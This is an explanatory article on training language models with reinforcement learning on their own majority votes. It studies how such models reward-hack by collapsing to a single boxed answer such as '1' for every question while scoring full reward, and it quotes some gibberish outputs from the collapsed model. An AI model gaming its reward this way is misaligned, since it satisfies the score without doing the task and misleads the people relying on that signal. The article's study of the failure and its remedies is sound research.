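# Degenerate Consistency Exploits in Majority-Vote Self-Reward Training

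## How a model is trained on its own majority vote

A language model trained on its own majority vote can end up giving the same answer, such as "1" or "0", to every question. It still earns full reward, because the training program checks only whether the model's answers to a question agree with each other.

Training a model on its own majority vote is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and then adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check against something known to be right, such as a reference answer or a set of software tests. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, credit this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, but say it is limited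 because people have to supply the answers. Supplying them is expensive and gets harder as models approach or pass expert level in a field. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, name clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where good labels are already hard to collect. Majority voting is appealing mainly because it needs no labels.

### Rollouts and advantages

The model in training is called the policy, a probability distribution over possible responses to a question. At each step, the training program draws a batch of questions and samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to each one, often 16 or 32. A small program called the answer extractor takes the final answer from each rollout, usually from the last \boxed{} expression (a typesetting command that draws a box around a result). It ignores the rest of the rollout, so careful algebra and gibberish get the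 same reward if they end in the same answer.

In ordinary training the program compares the extracted answer with the gold label, meaning the known correct answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. What moves the policy, though, is the advantage: how a rollout's reward compares with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

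$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of its group, and $s$ is either the standard deviation of the group's rewards or simply 1. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does nearly the same thing, except that it subtracts the mean reward of the *other* rollouts and leaves out the one it is scoring. The program then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

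The advantage applies to the whole response, so the update reinforces the reasoning along with the answer, even though the reward depended only on the answer. If all rollouts in a group score the same, whether 0 or 1, every advantage in the group is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update.

Many runs, but not all, add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started from. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the starting model gives it. Designers either subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the training loss, with a weight that sets its strength.

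### The vote in place of the label

Training on votes changes very little of this process. The program finds the most common final answer among the rollouts for a question and uses it, as a pseudo-label, in place of the gold label. A rollout gets a vote reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not.

In a hypothetical example, a policy produces eight rollouts for the question "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" The correct answer is 12.

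1. The extractor reads off eight final answers: 12, 10, 12, 6, 12, 10, 9 and 8.
2. The program counts them. The answer 12 has three votes, 10 has two, and 6, 8 and 9 have one each. So 12 becomes the pseudo-label, with a vote share of 3/8. "Majority" in this literature means the most common answer, which need not have more than half the votes.
3. The three rollouts that end in 12 get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375, the same number as the vote share.
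4. With $s = 1$, each winning rollout has an advantage of +0.625 and each losing one −0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these +1.29 and −0.77. Under RLOO they are +0.71 and −0.43.
5. The update makes responses like the three winners more likely. The next time this question comes up, perhaps five rollouts in eight end in 12, and the program counts afresh.

None of the five steps uses an answer key. If the policy had favored 10, the same steps would have reinforced 10 and suppressed the rollouts that had the right answer. In either case, the loop stops changing the policy when all eight rollouts agree, because the advantages are then zero.

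When answers tie, Fang and colleagues take the shortest one. They also discard questions whose vote share is above or below set limits, partly because a unanimous group provides no training signal.

### Why agreement seemed to track correctness

The case for the vote comes from work on decoding, which means choosing a trained model's output without training it further. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. One of their examples asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it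 took the most likely word at each point, but two sampled responses that set up the calculation differently both reached the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of responses that agreed with the vote was also highly correlated with accuracy.

Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and makes diverse mistakes. As long as no single wrong answer also reaches 30%, the right answer will win a large enough vote.

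This is an example of the generation-verification gap, which means that a model can be better at picking a correct answer out of several of its own attempts than at producing one in a single attempt. With majority voting, the gap is the accuracy of the vote minus the accuracy of a single response, or about 18 points for PaLM-540B on GSM8K. When the gap is positive, training on the vote can improve the policy. But the gap depends on mistakes being scattered across different answers, which is not always the case. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex reasoning tasks, and that the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

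In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 responses per question from PaLM-540B, kept every response that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on those. The model's GSM8K accuracy, measured with majority voting both before and after fine-tuning, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They had no way to remove wrong majority answers, but relied on the fact that these tended to have fewer supporting responses and so added fewer training examples. For example, a wrong answer reached by nine responses adds nine training examples, compared with 28 for a right answer reached by 28 responses.

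Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, paired the most-voted response to each question with the least-voted one and trained Llama-3 8B to prefer the most-voted. They dropped questions on which the leading answer had less than half the votes, and gave more weight to pairs with a wide margin. Two rounds raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%, within half a point of the same kind of training with gold labels. There was a mild early sign of trouble, as the model agreed with itself more after each round and losing responses became hard to find. The researchers had to draw extra samples at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random.

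Both methods kept the pseudo-labels fixed while the model trained on them, so the model could not change the vote used to grade it. This was a safeguard, although neither group presented it as one. Prasad and colleagues recomputed the labels once, between rounds.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

In April 2025, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the majority vote inside the reinforcement learning loop, taking a new vote at every step from the current policy's own rollouts. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, a form of test-time training in which the model trains on the unlabelled test questions before answering them. For each question, TTRL sampled 64 rollouts, took their majority answer as the pseudo-label, and then used 32 of the rollouts for the GRPO update.

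The gains were large for the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, went from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when graded on single responses. On AIME 2024, a much harder exam, it went from 12.9% to 40.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) also notes that in the same experiments, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% with 64 samples per question. A single response from the trained model was therefore correct more often than a 64-way vote of the original one. When Zuo and colleagues trained on the same questions with gold labels, the accuracy curve looked much the same.

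Other results were mixed. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15 points on MATH-500, but Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself lost 1.4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each part, the model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. They attributed the gap to the model knowing too little about the harder material.

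Training on the majority vote for one question mostly strengthens whichever answer already leads, so any rise in majority accuracy has to come largely from training on other questions, as Wilson and colleagues point out. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that helps with one can help with many. This sharing presumably also lets bad habits spread.

Zuo and colleagues used what they called the "lucky hit" to explain why wrong pseudo-labels did so little harm. Suppose that eight rollouts on the divisor question end in 10, 10, 6, 9, 8, 18, 24 and 36. The pseudo-label, 10, is wrong, so two rollouts get a reward they should not. The other six get 0, as they would have with the gold label. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards matched the gold rewards, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most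 frequent one made up just 16.6% of the total. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model solves only about 13% of the problems. Giving every rollout 0 would match the gold rewards about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it.

The scatter also disappears as training succeeds. On MATH-500 the gap between the vote and a single response was about 20 points before training and about 2 points after, so little room remains for the policy to improve by learning from the vote. The remaining training signal comes from questions on which the policy still gives different answers. In GRPO the total upward push on the winning rollouts is largest when the vote is split evenly, and it falls towards zero as the vote nears unanimity. Huang and colleagues' method did the opposite and took the most training examples from the questions with the largest majorities.

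Zuo and colleagues listed ways their method could fail, mainly badly chosen settings and a model too weak for its questions, but they did not list a model giving the same answer to every question. They wrote that a majority-vote reward "mitigates reward hacking", which is raising a score without doing the task it is meant to measure. A month later, another group described a mathematics training run that ended with the model answering "1" to every question.

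### Two ways to agree on a wrong answer

A policy can reach a unanimous wrong answer in two different ways. Suppose the training set has two questions, "What is 17 × 6?" and "How many primes are below 20?", and that after long training every rollout for a given question gives the same answer.

| State of the policy | 17 × 6 | Primes below 20 | Vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 102 | 8 | 1 for every rollout |
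| Question-specific wrong majority | 112 | 9 | 1 for every rollout |
| Uniform-answer collapse | 1 | 1 | 1 for every rollout |

A question-specific wrong majority is a wrong most-common answer that differs from question to question. In the table, 112 comes from a slip in carrying and 9 from counting 1 as a prime. The policy's answers still depend on the question, but they have converged on a particular mistake for each one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer wins the vote and is rewarded, which increases its vote share each round. The mistake has to be popular on that question to begin with, and the policy can get that question badly wrong while improving on another.

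In uniform-answer collapse, the policy gives the same final answer to all or nearly all questions. The answer no longer depends on the question, so a response of "1" to 17 × 6 is not a carrying error. Accuracy falls to the fraction of questions for which that answer is correct.

The training program's reward and vote share are at their maximum in all three rows of the table, so neither can be used to tell these states apart. Checking a handful of questions against gold labels exposes both failures. Counting the distinct final answers across a few hundred varied questions distinguishes the two failures without any labels, because a policy with question-specific errors still produces many different answers, while a collapsed policy produces a single answer or close to it.

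Much of the later research on vote rewards is about the question-specific kind. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still noted the lack of a formal framework for when self-generated pseudo-labels are reliable. Vote share is a natural basis for such a framework because it tracked accuracy well in untrained models, but any measure based on it alone will rate a policy that answers "1" to every question as perfectly reliable.

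## A maths model that answered "1" to every question

The model that ended up answering "1" to everything was trained with Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which its developers published in May 2025 and revised that October. SRT uses the same vote reward that Zuo and colleagues introduced in April 2025 for training on test questions. The SRT researchers wanted to know whether a model could keep improving from its own votes indefinitely, so they trained on large sets of questions, tested on exams outside those sets, and let the runs continue after the early gains.

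### The set-up

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the small mathematics model from the earlier work. At each step, the training program drew 16 questions and sampled 32 responses to each, 512 in all. Each response could be up to 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. RLOO turned the vote rewards into advantages.

The program also subtracted a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, from each rollout's reward. If a response has become 10⁴³ times more probable than it was under the starting model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 100, so the penalty is about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for agreeing with the majority.

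The researchers used three training sets:

- DAPO, a public collection of difficult competition-style problems, with 17,398 questions left after they removed duplicates.
- MATH-12K, about 12,000 problems that are easier on the whole.
- The AIME exams from 1983 to 2023.

For each set, they also trained a comparison copy of the model on gold labels. They tested both copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of problems from the AMC, an easier competition that feeds into the AIME. Each score is the average accuracy over 32 responses per question, so it measures how often a single response is right, not how often the majority vote is. The tests are small, with only 30 questions in each AIME set, so a gap of a few points between two curves means little.

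### Rise and fall on DAPO

For the first few hundred steps on DAPO, the model trained on votes did about as well as the one trained on gold labels. The October revision, which added synthetic reasoning tasks, also reported that the votes improved during training. Better votes meant better pseudo-labels for the next steps, which is the loop people hoped this kind of training would produce.

Early parity is weaker evidence with this model, though. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.6 points on MATH-500 from gold labels and 23.2 from majority votes, but also gained at least 15 points from rewards that were random or otherwise broken. Much of the early rise in the SRT runs may therefore have had little to do with whether the votes were right. This doubt does not extend to the vote-trained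 model's later collapse, because the gold-label run did not collapse.

The vote-trained model's accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then dropped on all three tests, while the gold-label run kept improving. At around the same time, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Someone watching only the vote reward would have thought the model had suddenly improved.

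Step counts are hard to compare between experiments, so it helps to convert them into data:

| Point in the run | Questions drawn | Share of DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Step 400 | 6,400 | 37% of one pass |
| Step 600 | 9,600 | 55% of one pass |
| Step 1,087 | about 17,400 | one full pass |
| Step 1,200 | 19,200 | 1.1 passes |

If the program went through the questions in ordinary shuffled passes, the decline started before any question had come up twice, so the policy can't have become certain of a wrong answer to each question through repeated practice on it. It applied what it learned on some questions to others it had never seen, including those in the held-out tests.

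### What the collapsed model wrote

The researchers printed the model's responses to three questions after 1,200 steps. The correct answers in the table are easy to work out by hand.

| Question | Correct answer | Response at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| How many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5? | 8 | `espionage— \boxed{1}` |
| What is 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³? | 3159 | `drained, \boxed{1} Zac MemoryStream` |
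| In which bases above 9 is "17" a divisor of "97"? | 21 and 49 | `-/////\boxed{1}` |

The answer extractor reads only the 1 inside the box, so "espionage" and "MemoryStream" have no effect on the score. The three responses share almost no text except the box, but they count as identical votes. With gold labels, each would get 0.

The starting model wasn't especially good at these questions either, but it did at least attempt them. On the first, it correctly found that 44 is the largest whole number whose square is below 2023. On the second, it wrote some code and boxed 4046, which is wrong. On the third, it set up the right equation.

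Some of the starting model's responses also ran out of tokens before reaching a boxed answer, so they couldn't match the majority. A response of half a dozen tokens avoids this risk, which may have given short responses an extra advantage over long attempts at hard problems on DAPO. This is only a guess from how the reward works.

The stray tokens fit with another measurement. On the full DAPO set, the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is, rose sharply as the model collapsed. The text around the answer became close to random, even though the answer itself was fixed. Once every rollout has a 1 in the box, the majority vote gives the same reward whatever the surrounding text is, and the KL penalty is too weak to constrain that text much.

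The model presumably settled on 1 because it is a common answer to mathematics problems and was already one of its more frequent outputs when training began. Any other fixed answer would have earned the same reward.

### Other training sets and a larger model

The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, which has twice as many parameters and was pretrained differently. It lacks the extra reasoning training that the standard Qwen3-14B received.

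| Training set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Level with gold labels early on, then collapse | Collapse |
| MATH-12K | Similar gains to gold labels; collapse only after more than two passes | Stable |
| AIME 1983–2023 | Similar to gold labels or better over ten passes | Mixed results |

The larger model's collapse on DAPO makes a quirk of Qwen2.5-Math-7B a less likely explanation. But both models come from the same company, so the result doesn't show much about other model families.

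On MATH-12K, one pass takes about 750 steps at 16 questions a step, so the smaller model trained for more than 1,500 steps before it collapsed. On DAPO it was already producing gibberish at step 1,200. The number of updates alone therefore can't explain when the model collapses.

The AIME run completed ten passes over its problems without a collapse, but it may have ended too early to show one. The exam has 15 questions and at most two versions a year, so the years from 1983 to 2023 supply fewer than 1,000 problems. At 16 questions a step, ten passes take about 600 steps. On DAPO, the model was at or just past its peak after that many steps.

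The SRT researchers attribute the collapse partly to the reward itself, since giving the same answer to every question earns full marks by definition. They conjecture that the collapse comes sooner on some data because, when questions are hard, the model can more easily abandon what it learned in pretraining and become consistent than learn to solve the problems.

The contrast between DAPO and MATH-12K fits this conjecture, but the two datasets also differ in size and source. A better test would compare questions of different difficulty from the same source. One of the remedies described below comes close to this.

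### Training on thirty test questions

The researchers also used SRT for test-time training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and the model did not collapse. Accuracy rose, quickly levelled off and stayed there, while the vote reward approached its maximum. Majority votes over 32 responses were modestly more accurate after training than before, and the improvement was larger on larger test sets.

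When they looked at the outputs, they found that the model now gave the same answer each time it attempted a given question, for nearly every question, as the reward encourages. The answers still differed between questions, and many were right. On the other questions, the model had presumably settled on whichever wrong answer had been most common for that question. This is a much milder failure than answering "1" to everything, because the model keeps the answers it got right.

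The researchers also conjecture that training on 30 questions is safer than training on 17,398 because the training signal runs out sooner. With only 30 questions, the program returns to each one every couple of steps, so 600 steps at 16 questions a step would cover each question 320 times. The model's answers to each question soon become unanimous, because training strengthens the line of reasoning that already led to the most common answer. After that, the vote stops changing the model.

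On a large training set there are always new questions on which the rollouts disagree. The policy hasn't seen these questions before, so it can't make its rollouts unanimous by memorizing an answer to each. It is instead rewarded for anything that makes them agree on questions in general. Better reasoning makes agreement more likely, but the rollouts agree on every question if they always box a 1.

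This explanation also accounts for a case that the difficulty conjecture does not. AIME questions are hard for a 7-billion-parameter model, so if hard questions were enough to cause a collapse, training on 30 of them should have been dangerous. Later experiments that varied the number of training questions also found that small sets were safer. Set size may partly explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on test sets of at most a few hundred questions, did not report this kind of collapse.

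### Three remedies

The simplest remedy the researchers tried was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 questions, as a labelled validation set and chose the checkpoint where accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so this checkpoint was close to the best one for the other tests too. Labelling 174 questions takes far less work than labelling all 17,398.

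However, early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and gives up whatever the model could have learned later. If the peak comes at step 600, almost half of DAPO goes unused, while a model trained on gold labels is still improving then. Early stopping also needs some labels, which is a problem in fields where nobody has the answers. The jump in KL divergence is a warning sign that needs no labels, but it came when accuracy was already falling. A validation set can identify the best checkpoint from before the fall.

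Another remedy was to freeze the labels. The researchers had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on every question, stored the majority answers, and used them as the labels for reinforcement learning. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it did under SRT with fresh votes.

Huang and colleagues had the same safeguard, as did Prasad and colleagues within each round. For example, if the starting model's majority answer to the question about the number of divisors of 72 was 12, the stored label is 12. A policy whose rollouts all answer 1 would get full reward on this question with fresh votes, but gets none with the stored label. Any rollout that still answers 12 then has a large positive advantage. If 3% of the stored labels were 1, a policy that answered 1 to every question would have an average reward of 0.03.

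The drawback is that the stored labels never improve. If the starting model's majority answer to a question is wrong, the program rewards that wrong answer throughout training. This seems to have made little difference in practice. According to the October revision, the policy's own votes do improve during training, but fresh votes gave no clear advantage over stored ones in this comparison. One possible reason is that wrong labels can partly cancel out. Wilson and colleagues later found that wrong labels do little harm unless their errors push the model in the same direction.

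The third remedy was to train only on easier questions. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each DAPO question from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the easiest third, about 5,800 questions. They ranked the questions in two ways: by how often the model was right, which requires gold labels, and by vote share, which does not. Vote share is a reasonable guide because they measured it before training, when agreement still tracked correctness.

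Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both brought the model to about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with gold labels. That is striking for a method that can run without any labels, though the earlier caution about how easily Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves applies here too. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same subsets, which they had chosen using the smaller model's responses, and it didn't collapse either.

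Three passes over a third of DAPO take about 1,087 steps, the same as one pass over the whole set. Accuracy on the full set began to fall well before that many steps, so this comparison is more informative than the one with the AIME exams. The KL divergence was slightly higher than in the gold-label run but far lower than in the full SRT run, and the entropy did not rise sharply.

It is less clear why the easier questions helped. The original idea was that a model gains less by abandoning pretrained knowledge that already works. But the vote reward on the easy subset rose close to 1 very quickly and then settled at around 0.9. The researchers think the model probably had too little training signal left to learn the exploit, which would make this case resemble the one with 30 test questions. The subset is also smaller than the full set, so training on a random third of DAPO would help separate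 the effect of size from that of difficulty.

If the signal was only weak, the model may have been moving towards the same outcome more slowly. The researchers say a collapse could still happen on the easy questions with more training, although they did not observe one.

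## Why the vote cannot penalise one wrong answer given everywhere

The vote reward would not prevent a collapse on the easier questions either, because a policy that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum score.

### The constant answer as an optimum

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the policy puts the same final answer $c$ in the box for every question.

1. For any question, the answer extractor reads $c$ from all the rollouts.
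2. The most common answer is $c$, so $c$ becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Every rollout matches the pseudo-label and gets a reward of 1.
4. No rollout can get more than 1, so no other policy has a higher average reward.
5. The policy's accuracy is the share of questions whose gold label happens to be $c$.

If 1 is the right answer to 3% of the questions, a policy that always answers 1 has an accuracy of 3% and a vote reward of 100%. The argument holds for any number of rollouts, any model and any set of questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SRT, reaches the same conclusion about SRT's reward.

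In SRT, the program counts votes only among rollouts with an extractable answer, and drops a question if there are none. A policy that stopped boxing answers altogether would receive no reward, which may be why the collapsed model's gibberish still contained a well-formed box.

Any policy that always gives the same answer to the same question gets full reward, whatever the answers are. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ ways to assign one answer to each of 30 questions. One of these assignments is fully correct and 1,000 give the same answer to every question, but all of them get the same vote reward. Which one a model learns depends on where it starts and how training changes it.

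Several variants of the vote also fail to penalise a model that gives the same wrong answer to every question. He et al. tabulate rewards based on agreement between rollouts, and none of these compares answers to different questions. Co-Reward, for example, adds a second vote on a paraphrase of the question, and EMPO rewards each rollout by the share of its group that gives an equivalent answer. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward under both.

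Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that exploits majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Their proposed reward, CoVo, also scores the reasoning. After each step of a response, the program checks to which of the group's final answers the model now assigns the highest probability. The reward is higher if the steps point early and steadily to the response's own answer. But if every response ends in 0, the steps have only one candidate to point to, so this part of the reward also reaches its maximum.

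### How the vote treats a dissenting rollout

An optimal policy isn't necessarily stable. In principle, a collapsed policy could sample a correct answer and training could reinforce it, so stability depends on how the update treats a rollout that disagrees with the majority.

If the vote share is $v$, the mean reward in the group is $v$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. GRPO then gives these advantages:

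$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{dissent}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

| Vote share | Each majority rollout | Each dissenting rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 8/16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12/16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15/16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16/16 | 0 | none left |

The update penalises each rollout that disagrees with the majority more heavily when such rollouts are rarer. If a nearly collapsed policy answers 17 × 6 with "1" fifteen times and with 102 once, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. A gold label would reverse the signs of these advantages without changing their sizes.

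The correct answer could still win by luck, but if the policy gives it one time in sixteen, the chance that it makes up more than half of a group of 16 answers is about one in nine million.

At $v = 1$ every advantage is zero, so the vote provides no signal to leave a unanimous wrong answer.

### Reward accuracy under a growing wrong majority

The "lucky hits" that limit the harm from wrong pseudo-labels early on disappear as the wrong majority grows.

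Let $g$ be the share of rollouts with the correct answer, and suppose that the majority answer is wrong. The majority rollouts, a share $v$, get 1 when they should get 0. The correct ones, a share $g$, get 0 when they should get 1. Only the remaining rollouts get the right reward, so

$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - v - g$$

| Group of rollouts | $v$ | $g$ | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
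| 18 of 32 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 15 of 16 share a wrong answer, 1 is correct | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example in the second row. More than 30% of the rollouts are correct, a higher share than in the first row, but the rewards are much less accurate. The formula applies only to questions with a wrong majority, because a correct majority makes every reward right. Under uniform-answer collapse, the average reward accuracy over all questions therefore equals the policy's accuracy. If the policy always answers 1, and 1 is the right answer to 3% of the questions, that average is 3%.

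Averages can hide the problem before this point. Shen and colleagues audited a vote-trained run on MATH-500 that did not collapse. Its reward accuracy was 94.7% at the start and 94.2% at the end, but by then 82% of the remaining errors were wrong answers that had received a reward of 1.

### The strength of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that doesn't depend on the vote, so it still pulls a unanimous policy back towards the starting model. But the pull is weak, and as soon as it brings back some other answers, the vote makes them less likely again.

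If collapsing raises a policy's average vote reward from 0.5 to 1, the KL penalty at the SRT coefficient of 0.001 cancels that gain only when the divergence reaches 0.5/0.001 = 500 nats. A nat is the unit of divergence when using the natural logarithm.

A collapse needs far less than that. The way to make the starting model always answer 1 with the least divergence is to keep only the responses that already end in 1 and scale up their probabilities. If 3% of its responses to a question end in 1, each becomes about 33 times more probable. The divergence is ln 33, or 3.5 nats, and the penalty is 0.0035. If only one response in a million ends in 1, the penalty is still only 0.014.

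The penalty does break the tie between optimal policies. A policy that becomes certain of an answer that started at 40% diverges from its starting point by 0.9 nats, compared with 3.5 nats for an answer that started at 3%. The constant policy therefore scores below the best possible, but only by 0.0026.

A penalty coefficient of about 0.14 would cancel the whole gain in this example. But it would penalise raising a correct answer from 3% to certainty just as heavily, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved. He and colleagues tried a coefficient of 0.005, five times the SRT value, and it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They think the policy was oscillating between the pull of the reward and the pull of the penalty. A simpler explanation is that, at this coefficient, a gain of 0.5 still outweighed the penalty for any move of less than 100 nats.

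### A proof that training ends in certainty

He and colleagues also prove that repeated training on votes drives a policy to certainty. Take a single question, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer at round $k$. If each round of training fully optimized the vote reward, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new probability would be

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{\alpha p_k}{\alpha p_k + (1 - p_k)}, \qquad \alpha = e^{1/\beta}$$

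This multiplies the weight on the majority answer by $\alpha$, whether or not that answer is right, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and a starting probability of 0.40, the majority answer's probability rises to 0.57, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91 over the first four rounds, and reaches 0.9985 after ten.

In practice, each round is a single update that covers only part of this distance. The theorem allows for that, and needs two assumptions:

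- **Majority stability.** The most common answer to the question is the same in every round.
- **Effective learning.** Every update raises the probability of that answer. The proof uses a slightly stronger version, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance.

Under these assumptions $p_k$ converges to 1, and the remaining error, $1 - p_k$, shrinks geometrically. The rate that He and colleagues quote, $e^{-1/\beta}$, holds only in the limit and only if every round reaches its optimum. In the example above, that rate would halve the error each round, but the first round only reduces it from 0.60 to 0.43. One inequality in the proof is reversed, but the conclusion still holds because the error shrinks by a larger factor each round as $p_k$ rises, so the first round's factor can serve as the bound.

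The theorem also assumes that the KL penalty is measured from the current policy, so it resets each round. If it were measured from the starting model instead, the probability in the example would stop at 0.57. The choice makes little difference at the penalty strengths people use. At $\beta = 0.005$, $\alpha$ is about $10^{87}$, so even one fully optimized round brings the probability close to 1.

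To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers started with between 7% and 15% of the rollouts and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. None of the four ever lost its lead. An answer can therefore take over from a small lead, at least when the model trains on a single problem and there are enough rollouts to identify the leading answer reliably.

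In a similar result (Proposition 1), Zhang and colleagues state that the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1 under a vote reward, and that reward hacking follows if this answer is wrong. They assume a small KL coefficient and a tabular policy, meaning one with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every question.

Their proof shows that the probability keeps rising and can't exceed 1, and concludes that it must approach 1. That doesn't follow, since the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on also keeps rising but never passes 0.5. The conclusion still holds for a tabular policy, because each increase shrinks to zero only as the probability approaches 1, so the probability can't level off earlier.

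### From certainty to a single shared answer

Both results predict that the policy becomes certain of whichever answer led on each question at the start. If those answers were wrong, the model settles on a separate wrong answer for each question, such as 112 for 17 × 6 and 9 for the number of primes below 20. Neither result explains a model that answers "1" to everything, because the leading answer to both questions would have to change to "1", which the majority-stability assumption rules out.

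The theorem's prediction about the text is also wrong. Under the theorem, the final policy should still write the starting model's responses, but only those that end in the majority answer. The collapsed SRT model instead wrote "espionage" and a box.

Both proofs leave out the parameters that a real model shares between questions. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume a tabular policy, while He and colleagues follow one question at a time.

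This sharing can have strong effects. In other experiments, He and colleagues trained a model on six problems separately, with a reward based on its confidence in its own responses instead of on the vote. On each problem, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

In a harsher test, they sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the pseudo-labels, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The vote reward reached 1 while accuracy fell to zero on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. They present this as confirmation that the predicted end point is reachable. Becoming certain about the training questions shouldn't by itself remove every correct answer on three other exams, so the damage must have spread through the model's shared parameters. Making so many updates on old rollouts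 is extreme, so the test shows little about how quickly ordinary training would do the same.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how shared parameters can turn many separate votes into a single answer. Suppose there are 1,000 questions. On 50 of them, "1" is the leading answer, with a probability of 50%. On the other 950, "1" has a probability of 5% and a different answer leads on each question. Suppose also that training can change only a general preference for answering "1". This assumption is crude, but when each question comes up only once, as in the first pass over DAPO, only changes that carry over between questions can accumulate.

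When advantages are not divided by the rewards' standard deviation, training on a question where "1" is the most likely answer, with probability $p$, raises the preference for "1" by $p(1-p)$. If another answer is the most likely, with probability $v$, training lowers that preference by $qv$, where $q$ is the probability of "1".

| | Easy set: other leaders at 40% | Hard set: other leaders at 10% |
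|---|---|---|
| Upward push from 50 questions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Downward push from 950 questions | 19.0 | 4.75 |
| Net push on "1" | −6.5 | +7.75 |

The answer "1" starts to become less common on the easy set, but on the hard set it becomes more common even though it loses the vote on 950 of the 1,000 questions, because the winning answers there are too uncommon to push it down. Once training has doubled the weight on "1" relative to every other answer, "1" ties with the leading answer on those 950 questions, at 9.5% each, and the net push is still positive, at 2.5. Just beyond this point, "1" wins the vote on all 1,000 questions and the net push jumps to 93.

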